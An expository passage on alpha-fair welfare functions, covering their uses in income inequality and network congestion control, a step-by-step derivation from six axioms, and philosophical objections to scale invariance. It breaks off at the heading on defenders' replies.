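# The axioms behind alpha-fairness and the objections to them

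## Alpha-fair allocations and what it means to derive them from axioms

Alpha-fairness is a family of rules for dividing something, such as income, medical care or the capacity of a communication network, among several parties. A single number, alpha, sets how much priority the worse-off receive. At alpha = 0, only the total counts. As alpha grows without bound, the rule approaches one that makes the smallest share as large as possible. Economists and network engineers arrived at the family separately, and theorists in both fields have derived the whole family, or particular members of it, from short lists of general principles called axioms. People still disagree about whether to accept these axioms and about how much accepting them would settle.

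### The formula

Let u_i stand for the utility of party i, a positive number that measures how well that party does. Depending on the problem, it might be an income, a number of healthy years of life, or just the amount of the resource that the party receives. The alpha-fair welfare function W turns a list of utilities into one number:

W = the sum over all parties of u_i^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha), if alpha is zero or larger but not 1

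W = the sum over all parties of log u_i, if alpha = 1

An allocation is alpha-fair if it makes W as large as the available resources permit.

Dividing by (1 − alpha) makes each term increase with utility. At alpha = 2, for instance, the power u^(−1) falls as u rises, but dividing it by −1 gives −1/u, which rises. At alpha = 1 the division is undefined, so log u is used instead. The logarithm fits because, for every other alpha, a little extra utility for party i adds to W at the rate of u_i^(−alpha) per unit, and setting alpha = 1 in that rate gives 1/u_i, the slope of log u_i.

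Several cases of alpha-fairness have their own names. With alpha = 0, W is the sum of utilities, the classical utilitarian standard. With alpha = 1, W is the sum of the logarithms of utilities, so maximising it also maximises the product of utilities. Engineers call this proportional fairness, and when utilities are gains over what the parties would get without an agreement, it is the bargaining solution that John Nash derived from axioms in 1950. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2018) lists alpha = 2 as the minimum-delay case, because it minimises the sum of 1/u, and a data flow at rate u takes time 1/u to send one unit. As alpha tends to infinity, the limit is max-min fairness.

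Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, interpret alpha as setting the rate at which one party's gain offsets another's loss. One more unit for party i offsets a loss of (u_j/u_i)^alpha units for party j. If i has 10 and j has 20, the rate is 1 at alpha = 0, 2 at alpha = 1, 4 at alpha = 2 and 8 at alpha = 3. If j has 100 instead, the rates are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For a given alpha, only the ratio of the utilities matters, so parties at 1 and 2 trade at the same rate as parties at 10 and 20. The rates are exact only for small changes. At alpha = 1, raising i from 10 to 11 offsets a drop for j from 20 to about 18.2, slightly less than 2 units, because the ratio shrinks during the exchange.

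### Two links and three flows

A small network shows how much the allocation depends on alpha. It has two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One long flow of data crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow of its own. If the long flow runs at rate x and both links are full, each short flow runs at rate 1 − x, and the total rate is 2 − x.

Each unit given to the long flow therefore takes one unit from each of the two short flows. For alpha above zero, W is largest where the trade-off rate equals this two-to-one ratio, that is, where ((1 − x)/x)^alpha = 2. Solving for x gives the long flow's allocation, 1/(1 + 2^(1/alpha)).

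| alpha | Long flow | Each short flow | Total carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| no bound (limit) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 |

At alpha = 0 the long flow gets nothing. Moving from there to proportional fairness reduces total traffic by a sixth, and moving on to max-min fairness reduces the remaining traffic by a tenth.

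Mo and Walrand (2000) discussed this kind of network in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, the paper that introduced the general family to engineers, and called its fair allocation "a matter of controversy". An equal allocation could mean equal rates or equal use of capacity. One can defend the max-min allocation, which gives all three flows the same rate, but the long flow then uses half of both links, twice the capacity that either short flow uses. Proportional fairness gives the long flow half the rate of the others, so each flow uses the same total capacity, 2/3.

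Mo and Walrand point out that flows sharing a single link get equal rates when the designer maximizes the sum of any increasing, strictly concave function of their rates (strictly concave means that each extra unit adds less than the one before). Every alpha above zero gives such a function, so the choice among them doesn't affect the allocation on a single link. The value of alpha starts to matter when some parties need more resources to serve than others.

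### Where the family came from

Economists know the formula from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper on measuring income inequality. His measure is based on what Sattinger (2019) describes as an "equally distributed equivalent income": the income that, if everybody had it, would yield the same social welfare as the actual unequal incomes. Take two people with incomes of 10 and 40. At alpha = 1 their equivalent income is 20, against an average of 25, so they could give up a fifth of their joint income without loss of social welfare if they split the rest equally. At alpha = 2 they could give up 36 percent. Economists who study inequality call alpha relative inequality aversion, as in *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021). Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors credit the 1970 paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently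 published similar ideas in 1969.

In 1997 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly proposed proportional fairness for data networks. An allocation is proportionally fair if, for any switch to another feasible allocation, the percentage changes in the flows' rates add up to zero or less. The equal split on the two-link network is not proportionally fair. Moving from it to rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 cuts the long flow's rate by a third and raises each short flow's rate by a third, so the percentage changes add up to a gain of 33 percent. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that simple rules for senders could bring a large network to the proportionally fair point. The rules generalise a known scheme in which each sender raises its rate in steady steps and cuts it by a fraction when the network signals congestion.

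Mo and Walrand then generalised Kelly's test by dividing each change in rate by the old rate raised to the power alpha. They proved that an allocation passes this test exactly when it maximises W, and that this allocation approaches max-min fairness as alpha grows. Their version also lets the designer weight each flow, while the unweighted formula treats all parties alike. More recently, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) trains cooperating AI agents to maximise W, using each agent's expected reward plus a small constant as its utility.

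Mo and Walrand offered their family as a definition that includes both proportional and max-min fairness, without deriving it from axioms. Other formulas also range from favouring the largest total to favouring the largest minimum. The sum of −e^(−alpha × u), for example, does so as alpha rises from near zero to very large values, but it gives different answers in between. At alpha = 2, it assigns the long flow 33 percent of each link, while the alpha-fair formula assigns it 41 percent. If both links become ten times as large, the first figure rises to 48 percent and the alpha-fair figure stays at 41. Preferring the alpha-fair formula to this one therefore requires a reason.

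### Deriving a rule from axioms

*Fair Distribution* (Moulin 2002), a textbook chapter on dividing resources, describes axioms as "the formal expression of such reasons". A characterisation theorem connects the reasons to a class of rules by showing that a rule satisfies the axioms if and only if it belongs to that class. Checking that the rules in the class satisfy the axioms is routine, but it is harder to prove that no other rule does.

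In one of Moulin's examples, two people claim $50,000 and $100,000 from a fund that holds $90,000. Suppose that people with equal claims must get equal shares, and add two axioms. Under truncation, a claim to more than the whole fund counts as a claim to the whole fund. Under concession, each person first receives whatever the other leaves unclaimed, and the rule then divides the remainder according to what is left of the claims. The smaller claimant leaves $40,000 unclaimed, which goes to the larger claimant. That leaves $50,000 in the fund, with claims of $50,000 and $60,000 outstanding. Truncation cuts the $60,000 claim to $50,000, so the claims are now equal and each person gets $25,000 of the remainder. The only division compatible with the axioms is therefore $25,000 for the smaller claimant and $65,000 for the larger.

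The theorem also helps people who dislike the result identify which assumption to reject. Someone who favours dividing the money in proportion to the claims, which gives shares of $30,000 and $60,000, has to reject truncation, because cutting the larger claim to $90,000 would change those shares.

These axioms, like Nash's bargaining axioms, apply to the allocation that a rule chooses for each problem. Other derivations of alpha-fairness put their axioms on a social welfare ordering, which is a complete and consistent ranking of lists of utilities from better to worse, including lists that the available resources could not achieve. A ranking carries more information than the choices that follow from it. For example, every alpha above zero leads to an equal split of a single link, so an observer could not infer alpha from that choice, even though the rankings for different alphas disagree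 about many unequal lists.

Axioms can also apply to a fairness index, a number that measures how even an allocation is. In the encyclopedia article *Fairness*, Lan compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). Dividing the smallest share by the largest gives 0.33 and 0.01. Jain's index, which is the square of the sum of the shares divided by the product of the number of parties and the sum of the squared shares, gives 0.86 and 0.41. The first allocation is therefore 33 times as fair as the second by one index and about twice as fair by the other. Many such indices ignore the overall amount. On the two-link network, they would give rates of 0.1 for everyone the same score as rates of 0.5 for everyone, though all three flows would be worse off at 0.1. The welfare function W always ranks the higher rates above the lower ones in such cases. But W does not measure evenness, and Lan finds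 it unclear what it would mean to say that alpha = 3 is "more fair" than alpha = 2.

For rankings, six axioms do most of the work:

- The Pareto principle: if someone does better and nobody does worse, the result is better.
- Symmetry: swapping which party has which utility makes no difference.
- Continuity: a small enough change in utilities never reverses a strict ranking.
- Separability: the ranking of two options does not depend on the utility levels of parties whom the choice leaves unaffected.
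- Scale invariance: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes a ranking.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle: a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off party that narrows the gap between them does not make things worse.

In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the next chapter of the same book, Moulin (2002) states that for positive utilities, the rankings that meet these requirements are exactly the alpha-fair family, with one ranking for each alpha from zero upwards. Max-min fairness appears only as the limit when alpha goes to infinity. The exponential formula is not scale invariant, which is why its answer depended on the size of the links.

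### Two charges against the axioms

One possible objection to a result like this is that the axioms are too weak, because they leave the disputed choice open. On the two-link network, an engineer who wants the long flow to run at 0.1 and another who wants it at 0.49 can both accept all six axioms; the first uses an alpha of about 0.3 and the second an alpha of about 17. Even the Pigou-Dalton principle, the only axiom that directly concerns inequality, doesn't settle their disagreement. It covers transfers that keep the total fixed, and on this network giving the long flow one more unit always takes a total of two units from the other flows. Chen and Hooker add that alpha has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, so it is hard to see what else the engineers could use to justify their choices.

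The opposite objection is that the axioms are too strong, because they assume something that one side of the dispute denies. Chen and Hooker raise this objection against Nash's derivation of alpha = 1. Under one of Nash's axioms, individual scale invariance, multiplying each party's utility by its own positive number does not change which allocation is chosen. Chen and Hooker object that this arguably rules out the comparisons between people needed to judge fairness.

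The six axioms for rankings are open to a similar complaint, since they presuppose welfarism, the view that only the list of utilities matters for ranking options. Moulin acknowledges that, on this view, the process that leads to a list of utilities has no ethical content of its own. An engineer might oppose the equal split because the long flow takes up twice as much capacity as either of the others, but the list (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) does not record that fact. The list would be the same if the three flows shared one link of capacity 1.5, and hardly anyone would object to an equal split in that case.

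## How the axioms lead to the alpha-fair formula

The six axioms lead to the alpha-fair family in three steps. First, the Pareto principle, continuity, separability and symmetry together imply that lists of utilities can be ranked by comparing sums. Scale invariance then fixes the form of the terms in each sum, and the Pigou-Dalton principle rules out negative values of alpha. The proof needs at least three parties, all with positive utilities.

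### From a ranking to a sum

Continuity makes it possible to give each list a score. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that for every continuous ranking there is a continuous function f that assigns higher numbers to better lists and equal numbers to equally good ones.

Without continuity, such a function may not exist. Leximin, for example, compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. *Social Welfare Orderings* (Endriss, 2008) gives a proof that no function represents this ranking, even for two parties. If a function f did represent it, there would be a gap between f(x, 3) and f(x, 4) for every x between 1 and 2, because (x, 4) ranks above (x, 3). If y is larger than x, then (y, 3) ranks above (x, 4), so the gaps for x and y cannot overlap. f would therefore need a separate gap for every number between 1 and 2, all of them between f(1, 3)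 and f(2, 4), but no interval can contain that many separate gaps.

A continuous f could still combine the utilities in all sorts of ways. Separability reduces these to addition. According to a theorem in Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, a ranking for three or more parties satisfies the Pareto principle, symmetry, continuity and separability if and only if it compares lists by the sum

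g(u_1) + g(u_2) + ... + g(u_n)

for some continuous, increasing function g. They state the theorem for all real utilities, and it holds equally for positive ones. Debreu had published a closely related theorem in 1960, and the proof also uses a result that Terence Gorman published in 1968. Separability means that one can rank outcomes for parties 1 and 2 without looking at anyone else, and likewise for parties 2 and 3. Gorman showed that when such groups overlap, the ranking must come from a sum with one function for each party. Symmetry then makes these functions identical.

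A measuring scale for utility shows where the addition comes from. Mark 0 is a utility of 1, and mark 1 is a slightly higher utility. Mark 2 is set so that one party at mark 2 and another at mark 0 is exactly as good as both at mark 1. Mark 3 is set so that one party at mark 3 and another at mark 0 is as good as one at mark 2 and another at mark 1, and later marks follow the same pattern. Because of separability, these comparisons between two parties hold whatever a third party has. If mark 1 is a utility of 2, the marks fall at 1, 2, 4 and 8 if the ranking uses the product of utilities, and at 1, 2, 3 and 4 if it uses the sum.

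A mark's number can serve as g if lists whose marks have the same total are equally good. For example, (3, 1, 0) must be as good as (2, 2, 0). These lists can't be compared directly from the definitions, but each can be compared with (2, 1, 1), where the third party has mark 1 instead of 0. With the second party fixed at mark 1, the definition of mark 3 makes (3, 1, 0) as good as (2, 1, 1). With the first party fixed at mark 2, the definition of mark 2 makes (2, 1, 1) as good as (2, 2, 0). The same argument works for higher marks. Smaller steps between marks give a finer scale, and continuity extends g to the utilities between marks.

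### Why two parties are not enough

With only two parties, there is no third to serve as a bridge. Blackorby and colleagues point out that separability also adds nothing to the Pareto principle in this case. If a choice leaves one party unaffected, only the other's utility differs between the options, and the Pareto principle already ranks them.

One ranking of two-party lists scores each list by its total plus its smaller utility, so (4, 2) scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. This ranking satisfies all six axioms. With mark 1 at a utility of 2, marks 0 to 3 fall at 1, 2, 4 and 6. Pairing mark 3 with mark 1 gives (6, 2), which scores 10, while two parties at mark 2 have (4, 4), which scores 12. A sum of g-values would have to rank these two lists equally, so no function g can produce this ranking as a sum, and the ranking is not alpha-fair.

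Adding up the parties' utilities but counting the smallest one twice violates separability, because the ranking of two options can depend on a party whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the first two parties could have either (2, 9) or (4, 6), while a third has 1 in both cases. The scores are 13 and 12, so (2, 9) is better. If the third party has 10 instead, the scores are 23 and 24, so (4, 6) is better.

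Moulin leaves the three-party condition out of *Cardinal Welfarism*, but the theorem needs it. To get a result for two parties, one can add an axiom that connects groups of different sizes, such as the population substitution principle used by Blackorby and colleagues. Under this principle, the whole list stays exactly as good when each member of a subgroup is given the subgroup's representative utility, which is the counterpart for utilities of Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent income. If the principle holds in every population of three or more, a single function g works for every population size, including two.

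### Scale invariance fixes the shape of g

Constructing the marks left two free choices, the utility at mark 0 and the size of the first step. So if two functions g and h give the same ranking when summed, they can differ only in their zero point and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. This means h = A × g + B, where A is positive and B can be any number.

Now multiply every utility by b. Under scale invariance the ranking stays the same, so the sum of g(b × u_i) must rank lists exactly as the sum of g(u_i) does. The two functions can then differ only by a multiplier and an added constant, both of which may depend on b:

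g(bu) = A(b) × g(u) + B(b)

Mathematicians call this a functional equation, because the unknown is a whole function. Adding a constant to g changes no ranking, so one may set g(1) = 0. Putting u = 1 into the equation then gives B(b) = g(b), and the equation becomes

g(bu) = A(b) × g(u) + g(b)

Swapping b and u leaves the left side unchanged, so it must leave the right side unchanged too. Setting the two versions of the right side equal and collecting terms gives

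g(u) × (A(b) − 1) = g(b) × (A(u) − 1)

If A(b) = 1 for every b, the functional equation reduces to g(bu) = g(b) + g(u). The only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this equation are positive multiples of log u.

If A(b) differs from 1 for some fixed b, the last equation gives g(u) = k × (A(u) − 1) for some constant k. Substituting this into the functional equation gives A(bu) = A(b) × A(u) for all b and u, and the only continuous solutions are powers. If we write A(2) as 2^p, then A(4) must be 4^p, A(8) must be 8^p and A(√2) must be (√2)^p, and continuity extends the pattern to all other values of u. So g(u) = k × (u^p − 1), where k has the same sign as p because g increases with u.

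Setting k = 1/p and p = 1 − alpha gives the alpha-fair term u^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha), apart from a constant that doesn't affect any ranking. At alpha = 2, for example, g(u) is −1/u, and doubling every utility halves g. The exponential −e^(−u) fails the test because doubling u squares e^(−u), and no single multiplier and constant can reproduce that for every u. Moulin lists the same solutions without solving the equation: positive powers of u, the logarithm, and negative powers with a minus sign in front. So far, alpha can be any number, including a negative one.

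### The Pigou-Dalton principle leaves alpha at zero or above

When lists of utilities are ranked by the sum of g(u_i), the Pigou-Dalton principle holds exactly when g is concave, meaning that each extra unit of utility adds no more to the sum than the one before. An extra unit adds to W at the rate u^(−alpha), which falls as u rises if alpha is positive, stays constant if alpha is zero and rises if alpha is negative. The principle therefore rules out negative alpha. At alpha = −1, for example, W is half the sum of squared utilities, so (1, 9) scores 41 and (5, 5) scores 25, and equalising the two utilities would lower W.

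The exponent p can therefore take any value up to and including 1, with the logarithm replacing the power at p = 0. At p = 1 (alpha = 0), the formula is the plain sum, which a transfer doesn't change. This case is allowed because the principle requires only that a transfer not make things worse. A stricter version that required an improvement would exclude it.

Every remaining ranking satisfies the axioms. Multiplying all utilities by b multiplies W by b^(1 − alpha), or adds the same constant to every list's score if alpha = 1, so no comparison changes. The other axioms hold because W is the sum of the same continuous, increasing and concave function applied to each party's utility.

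The Pigou-Dalton principle also makes one of the six axioms redundant, because together with continuity it implies symmetry. If two parties have utilities of 1 and 9, transferring 7.99 from the better-off party to the other gives 8.99 and 1.01. This narrows the gap from 8 to 7.98, so the outcome is no worse. By continuity, a complete swap to 9 and 1 is also no worse. The same argument applies to the swap back, so (1, 9) and (9, 1) are equally good. Mo and Walrand's version of the formula with unequal weights for flows therefore violates the Pigou-Dalton principle at every alpha.

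### Credit for the theorem, and the case of negative utilities

The theorem grew out of a method for stating which facts about utilities are meaningful. For instance, if only the ratios between utilities are meaningful, the ranking should be scale invariant. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004), Blackorby and Bossert name Kevin Roberts's *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980) among the works that developed this method. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), d'Aspremont and Gevers credit Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson with showing how adding separability to an invariance axiom leads to specific formulas. Moulin covered the subject in two textbooks, first in the chapter *Social welfare orderings* of *Axioms of Cooperative Decision Making* (1988) and later in *Cardinal Welfarism*.

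These works do not all permit the same exponents, because they differ on which utilities can occur. Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*, allowed utilities to be negative. For three or more parties, the Pareto principle, symmetry, continuity, separability and scale invariance then lead to functions of the form

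g(u) = u^r if u is zero or larger

g(u) = −β × |u|^r if u is negative

where r and β are positive numbers. Since r corresponds to 1 − alpha, every alpha of 1 or more has disappeared. The logarithm and the negative powers fall without limit as utility approaches zero, so no continuous function can extend them below it.

Adding the Pigou-Dalton principle rules out nearly all the remaining formulas. If r is above 1, equalising two positive utilities can lower the score, as it did with squares. If r is below 1, equalising two negative utilities can lower it. For example, with r = 1/2 and β = 1, utilities of −9 and −1 score −4, but −5 and −5 score about −4.5. This leaves only r = 1 with β at 1 or above, which gives either the plain sum or a sum that puts extra weight on negative utilities. The full range of alpha is therefore available only if all utilities are positive.

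### What other invariance axioms give

Translation invariance means that adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes a ranking. If it replaces scale invariance, the step from a ranking to a sum stays the same, and the functional equation becomes

g(u + a) = A(a) × g(u) + B(a)

Substituting u = log v turns adding to u into multiplying v, which gives the equation solved above. Its solutions are powers of v and log v, which in terms of u are exponentials and u itself. The Pigou-Dalton principle leaves only the plain sum and the sums of −e^(−γu), where γ is any positive number. Economists call these the Kolm-Pollak orderings, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. They include the exponential formula that assigned the long flow 33 percent of each link.

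Blackorby and Bossert state this theorem without the Pigou-Dalton principle, but their list of the formulas that satisfy their axioms omits the sum of e^(γu). This sum ranks unequal lists above equal ones with the same total, and excluding it requires an axiom against inequality.

Under a Kolm-Pollak ordering, the priority between two parties depends on the difference between their utilities, whereas under the alpha-fair formula it depends on the ratio. With γ = 0.1, a gain of one unit for a party at utility 10 offsets a loss of about 2.7 units for a party at 20, and the rate is the same between parties at 110 and 120. Under the alpha-fair formula with alpha = 1, the rate is 2 for the first pair and about 1.1 for the second.

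A ranking that satisfies both invariances must belong to both families. Their only common member is the plain sum, because no exponential is a rescaled and shifted copy of a power or a logarithm. Eric Maskin published this result in 1978. His other axioms were the Pareto principle, symmetry, continuity and separability, so none of his axioms concerns inequality. Utilitarianism follows from restricting which facts about utilities can count, because alpha must be zero if neither the zero nor the unit of the common scale means anything.

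Maskin's result depends on continuity. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, also in 1978, worked out what happens without it. They kept the Pareto principle, symmetry, separability and both invariances, and added a weak axiom called minimal equity. It requires at least one case in which a worse-off party gains, a better-off party loses, their order is not reversed, everyone else is unaffected, and the outcome is no worse than before. For three or more parties, every ranking that satisfies these axioms is either leximin or weakly utilitarian. Without minimal equity there is one more possibility, leximax, which compares the best-off first.

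A weakly utilitarian ranking ranks by total whenever totals differ but may break ties in some other way. For example, it could break ties by leximin, which ranks (4, 6) above (3, 7). This ranking violates continuity, because taking any amount from (4, 6), however small, puts it below (3, 7). The converse of the theorem is false, because some ways of breaking ties violate the other axioms.

Someone who insists on both invariances, along with the other axioms, therefore has very little choice about how much priority the worse-off receive. Under a weakly utilitarian ranking, distribution can matter only when totals are equal. Under leximin, (1.01, 2, 2) ranks above (1, 100, 100). The axioms rule out the alpha-fair rules between these extremes. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable,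 feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. Blackorby and colleagues count the informational requirements in favour of the plain sum, because any other additive rule requires people to compare gains and losses in the transformed utilities g(u), which Blackorby and colleagues find difficult to justify.

If utilities contain even less information, so that only comparisons of who is better off have meaning, then applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility must leave the ranking unchanged. The plain sum fails this test. Utilities of 1 and 9 have a larger total than 4 and 4, but after taking square roots both totals are 4. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more parties, leximin is the only ranking that passes and also satisfies the Pareto principle, symmetry, separability and minimal equity.

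The plain sum has a shorter derivation from a stronger form of translation invariance, under which the ranking of two lists stays the same when a different amount is added to each party's utility, provided the same amounts are used in both lists. For example, (9, 1) and (6, 4) have the same total. Subtracting 6 from the first party's utility and 1 from the second party's gives (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are equally good by symmetry, so the original lists are equally good too. Blackorby and colleagues extend the argument to all lists with equal totals, and the Pareto principle then ranks larger totals above smaller ones. The proof needs neither continuity nor separability. Endriss obtains a corresponding result for the product of utilities by replacing the separate additions with separate multiplications, an assumption called individual scale invariance.

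### Dropping one axiom at a time

The table below again assumes positive utilities. For each of the six original axioms, it lists the rankings that are allowed besides the alpha-fair family when that axiom is dropped and the other five are kept. For separability, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a large class of such rankings, including rules that weight parties by their rank.

Max-min fairness is absent because it violates two of the axioms. It treats (1, 5, 5) and (1, 9, 9) as equally good, which violates the Pareto principle. It also violates separability, because (2, 5) and (3, 3) are equally good for two parties if a third has 1, but (3, 3) is better if the third has 10. Leximin avoids both problems and violates only continuity.

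| Requirement dropped | Rankings that join the alpha-fair family | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle | Indifference among all lists, and some rankings that favour lower utilities | Smaller sums of squared utilities rank higher |
| Symmetry | None, because continuity and the Pigou-Dalton principle imply it | Weighted alpha-fair sums appear only if Pigou-Dalton goes too |
| Continuity | Leximin and rankings with special tie-breaking rules, among others | The plain sum, with leximin breaking ties |
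| Separability | Many rankings in which unaffected parties can matter | The total plus the smallest utility |
| Scale invariance | Sums of any continuous, increasing and concave function g | The Kolm-Pollak orderings |
| Pigou-Dalton principle | The same formula with alpha below zero | Larger sums of squared utilities rank higher |
| At least three parties | Two-party rankings that no sum can represent | The total plus the smaller utility |

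## Scale invariance: changing the unit and changing everyone's share

Scale invariance narrows the choice of formula more than any of the other five axioms, because it reduces the choice of a function g to the choice of alpha. The usual argument for it is only that a ranking should not depend on the unit used to measure utility.

Multiplying every number in a list by 1,000 can describe two different events. An engineer who switches from gigabits to megabits per second multiplies every rate by 1,000, but no flow carries more data than before. A company that makes its links a thousand times as fast also multiplies every rate by 1,000, and every flow does carry more. Scale invariance requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases. This is hard to dispute for a change of unit, but for faster links it is a substantive claim about distribution, namely that only the ratios between the parties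 matter, however much or little they all have.

### The argument from units

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, examines a version of the argument by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who favours the alpha-fair formula with alpha above zero. Adler assumes that well-being has ratios but no natural unit. It may be a fact that Bob is four times as well off as Ann, but not that his well-being is 4 rather than 12. Two sets of numbers that differ only by a common multiplier therefore contain the same information, and a ranking that treated them differently would depend on a difference that corresponds to no fact about well-being.

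Suppose one util equals three shmutils. Ann and Bob have 1 and 4 utils in one outcome and 2 utils each in another. In shmutils, these outcomes are (3, 12) and (6, 6). If a rule ranked (2, 2) above (1, 4) but (3, 12) above (6, 6), people would have to know whether the util or the shmutil was the correct unit before they could choose. Nebel agrees that this would be absurd, but denies that avoiding it requires scale invariance.

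### The same numbers for different facts

Amartya Sen observed in 1977 that doubling everyone's utility could mean either that everyone was better off or that the unit was half as large, and that the invariance axioms cover both cases. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) quotes the passage at length. Sen thought the requirement reasonable for a change of unit but quite restrictive for a real gain, and he offered no way to separate the two.

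Morreau and Weymark illustrate the problem with a rule that has a minimum acceptable level. If their numbers are read as life expectancies, policy x gives two people 40 and 70 years, and policy y gives them 50 each. The rule compares totals if everyone reaches at least 25 years under both policies, and otherwise compares the shorter life expectancy under each. Policy x therefore wins by 110 years to 100. If all four life expectancies are halved, x gives 20 and 35 years and y gives 25 each. One person now falls short of 25 years under x, so the rule compares the shorter life expectancies, and y wins by 25 years to 20.

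Next, suppose we count in half-years. The numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), but only the unit has changed, so policy y should still win. However, the standard framework applies a single ranking to lists of numbers without units, and that ranking has already put (40, 70) above (50, 50). Because the list (40, 70) does not record whether it refers to years or half-years, the rule counts as inconsistent, even though a person could follow it without confusion.

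Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, makes the same point with money, at an exchange rate of 100 yen to the dollar. The ranking of incomes ($1, $5, $10) against ($2, $3, $5) should stay the same when the incomes are converted to (¥100, ¥500, ¥1,000) and (¥200, ¥300, ¥500). Sakamoto sees little ethical basis for also requiring the same ranking of ($100, $500, $1,000) against ($200, $300, $500), where everyone is a hundred times richer. A rule that applies a concave function g to incomes in dollars can respect the conversion by applying g(0.01 × u) to incomes u in yen.

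For example, the exponential formula scores each list by adding up −e^(−u/$10) over its incomes u. The incomes ($1, $5, $10) score −1.88 and ($2, $3, $5) score −2.17, so the first list is better. Converting to yen also changes the constant from $10 to ¥1,000, which leaves the ratio of each income to the constant, and therefore the scores, unchanged. If real incomes rise a hundredfold and the constant stays at $10, the poorest person's term outweighs the others and the second list becomes better.

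A clerk who converted the incomes to yen but not the constant would divide 100, 500 and 1,000 by 10, exactly as in the calculation for the hundredfold rise, and would wrongly reverse the ranking. The argument from units in effect assumes that anyone using a rule with a constant must make this mistake.

Sakamoto also shows how much the axiom restricts a ranking even without separability. For any continuous ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, each list of utilities is as good as some list in which everyone has the same utility. Under scale invariance, this equal level rises in proportion to the original utilities. A standard theorem of calculus then implies that, wherever the level varies smoothly, it is a weighted sum of the utilities, where each party's weight is the rate at which the level rises with that party's utility. At alpha = 1, (10, 40) is as good as 20 for each. The weights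 are 1 and 1/4, since 10 + 40/4 = 20. For (20, 80), the equal level is 40 and the weights are still 1 and 1/4. The ranking must therefore apply the same weights to two societies with the same utility ratios, even if everyone in one is destitute and everyone in the other is comfortable.

### Three repairs and the rules they readmit

Morreau and Weymark address this problem by attaching a scale to every list. Years and half-years then have separate rankings, and axioms such as the Pareto principle apply only to lists on the same scale. An invariance axiom still requires the ranking for half-years to be a translation of the ranking for years. But any ranking for years that satisfies the other axioms can be translated to the other scales, so this kind of invariance excludes no such ranking on any given scale.

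Sakamoto adopts this approach and works out which formulas become possible again. With separability, they are the formulas that sum g across the parties, where g can be any continuous, increasing function. Sakamoto prefers a weaker axiom, under which an unaffected party can be ignored only if its rank also stays the same. The function can then differ from rank to rank, so a rule can give weight both to being poor and to being poorer than others.

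Nebel objects that Morreau and Weymark give up on finding one rule that works on every scale. *Utils and Shmutils* instead proposes treating well-being as physicists treat mass, as a quantity with a unit, so that a person has 2 utils rather than just the number 2. An exponent has to be a pure number, so the exponential formula must divide each utility by a constant amount of well-being. When the unit changes, this constant is converted along with the utilities.

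Growth laws have the same structure. If a tree doubles in height every year, its growth factor after time t is 2^(t/1 year), or equally 2^(t/12 months). Suppose Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, while Bob grows two trees for 21 months. Bob's trees end up taller on average. If each tree grew for twelve times as long, Ann's would be taller on average. This reversal doesn't show that the year is the one correct unit of time.

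Nebel points out that taking the logarithm of a quantity requires a constant, so the alpha-fair formula at alpha = 1 needs one too. But for a fixed number of parties, changing that constant doesn't affect any ranking. Other formulas can also be independent of the unit, but the alpha-fair formulas are special because they don't need a constant that affects the ranking.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and replaces the numbers with the degrees of well-being that they represent. These degrees are ordered and, where ratios make sense, any two can be combined into one. The combined degree could be interpreted as the value of living one life and then another. Combining a degree with itself gives a degree twice as great. The framework has no unit, so doubling everyone's well-being can only mean a real change. The exponential rule still makes sense because it needs only ratios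 to some fixed degree.

Even the link between ratio scales and multiplication is a convention. We usually choose numbers so that combining two degrees means adding their numbers. If we replaced each number u with e^u, combining would mean multiplying, and the harmless changes of scale would raise every number to the same power instead of multiplying it by the same constant.

The table below shows four kinds of rule that these repairs allow again, with examples adapted from Nebel's two papers. In each example, multiplying everyone's actual share by the same factor changes the ranking.

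| Rule | Original ranking | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Priority to the worse-off only below a threshold of 50 | (45, 45) is better than (60, 30) | Doubled: (90, 90) and (120, 60) are equally good |
| The total, counting each person's utility minus a critical level of 5 | Adding a person at 1 to a person at 10 makes things worse | Ten times higher: adding a person at 10 to a person at 100 makes things better |
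| The exponential formula with a constant of 10 | (10, 10) is better than (5, 20) | Halved: (2.5, 10) is better than (5, 5) |
| Concern for equality that grows faster than the gap | (0, 4) and (1, 1) are equally good | 25 times higher: (25, 25) is better than (0, 100) |

Each of these rules has problems, and Nebel does not endorse them all. But someone who rejects a poverty threshold should have to argue that it is unimportant, not just point out that its numerical value depends on the currency.

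### What defenders can reply

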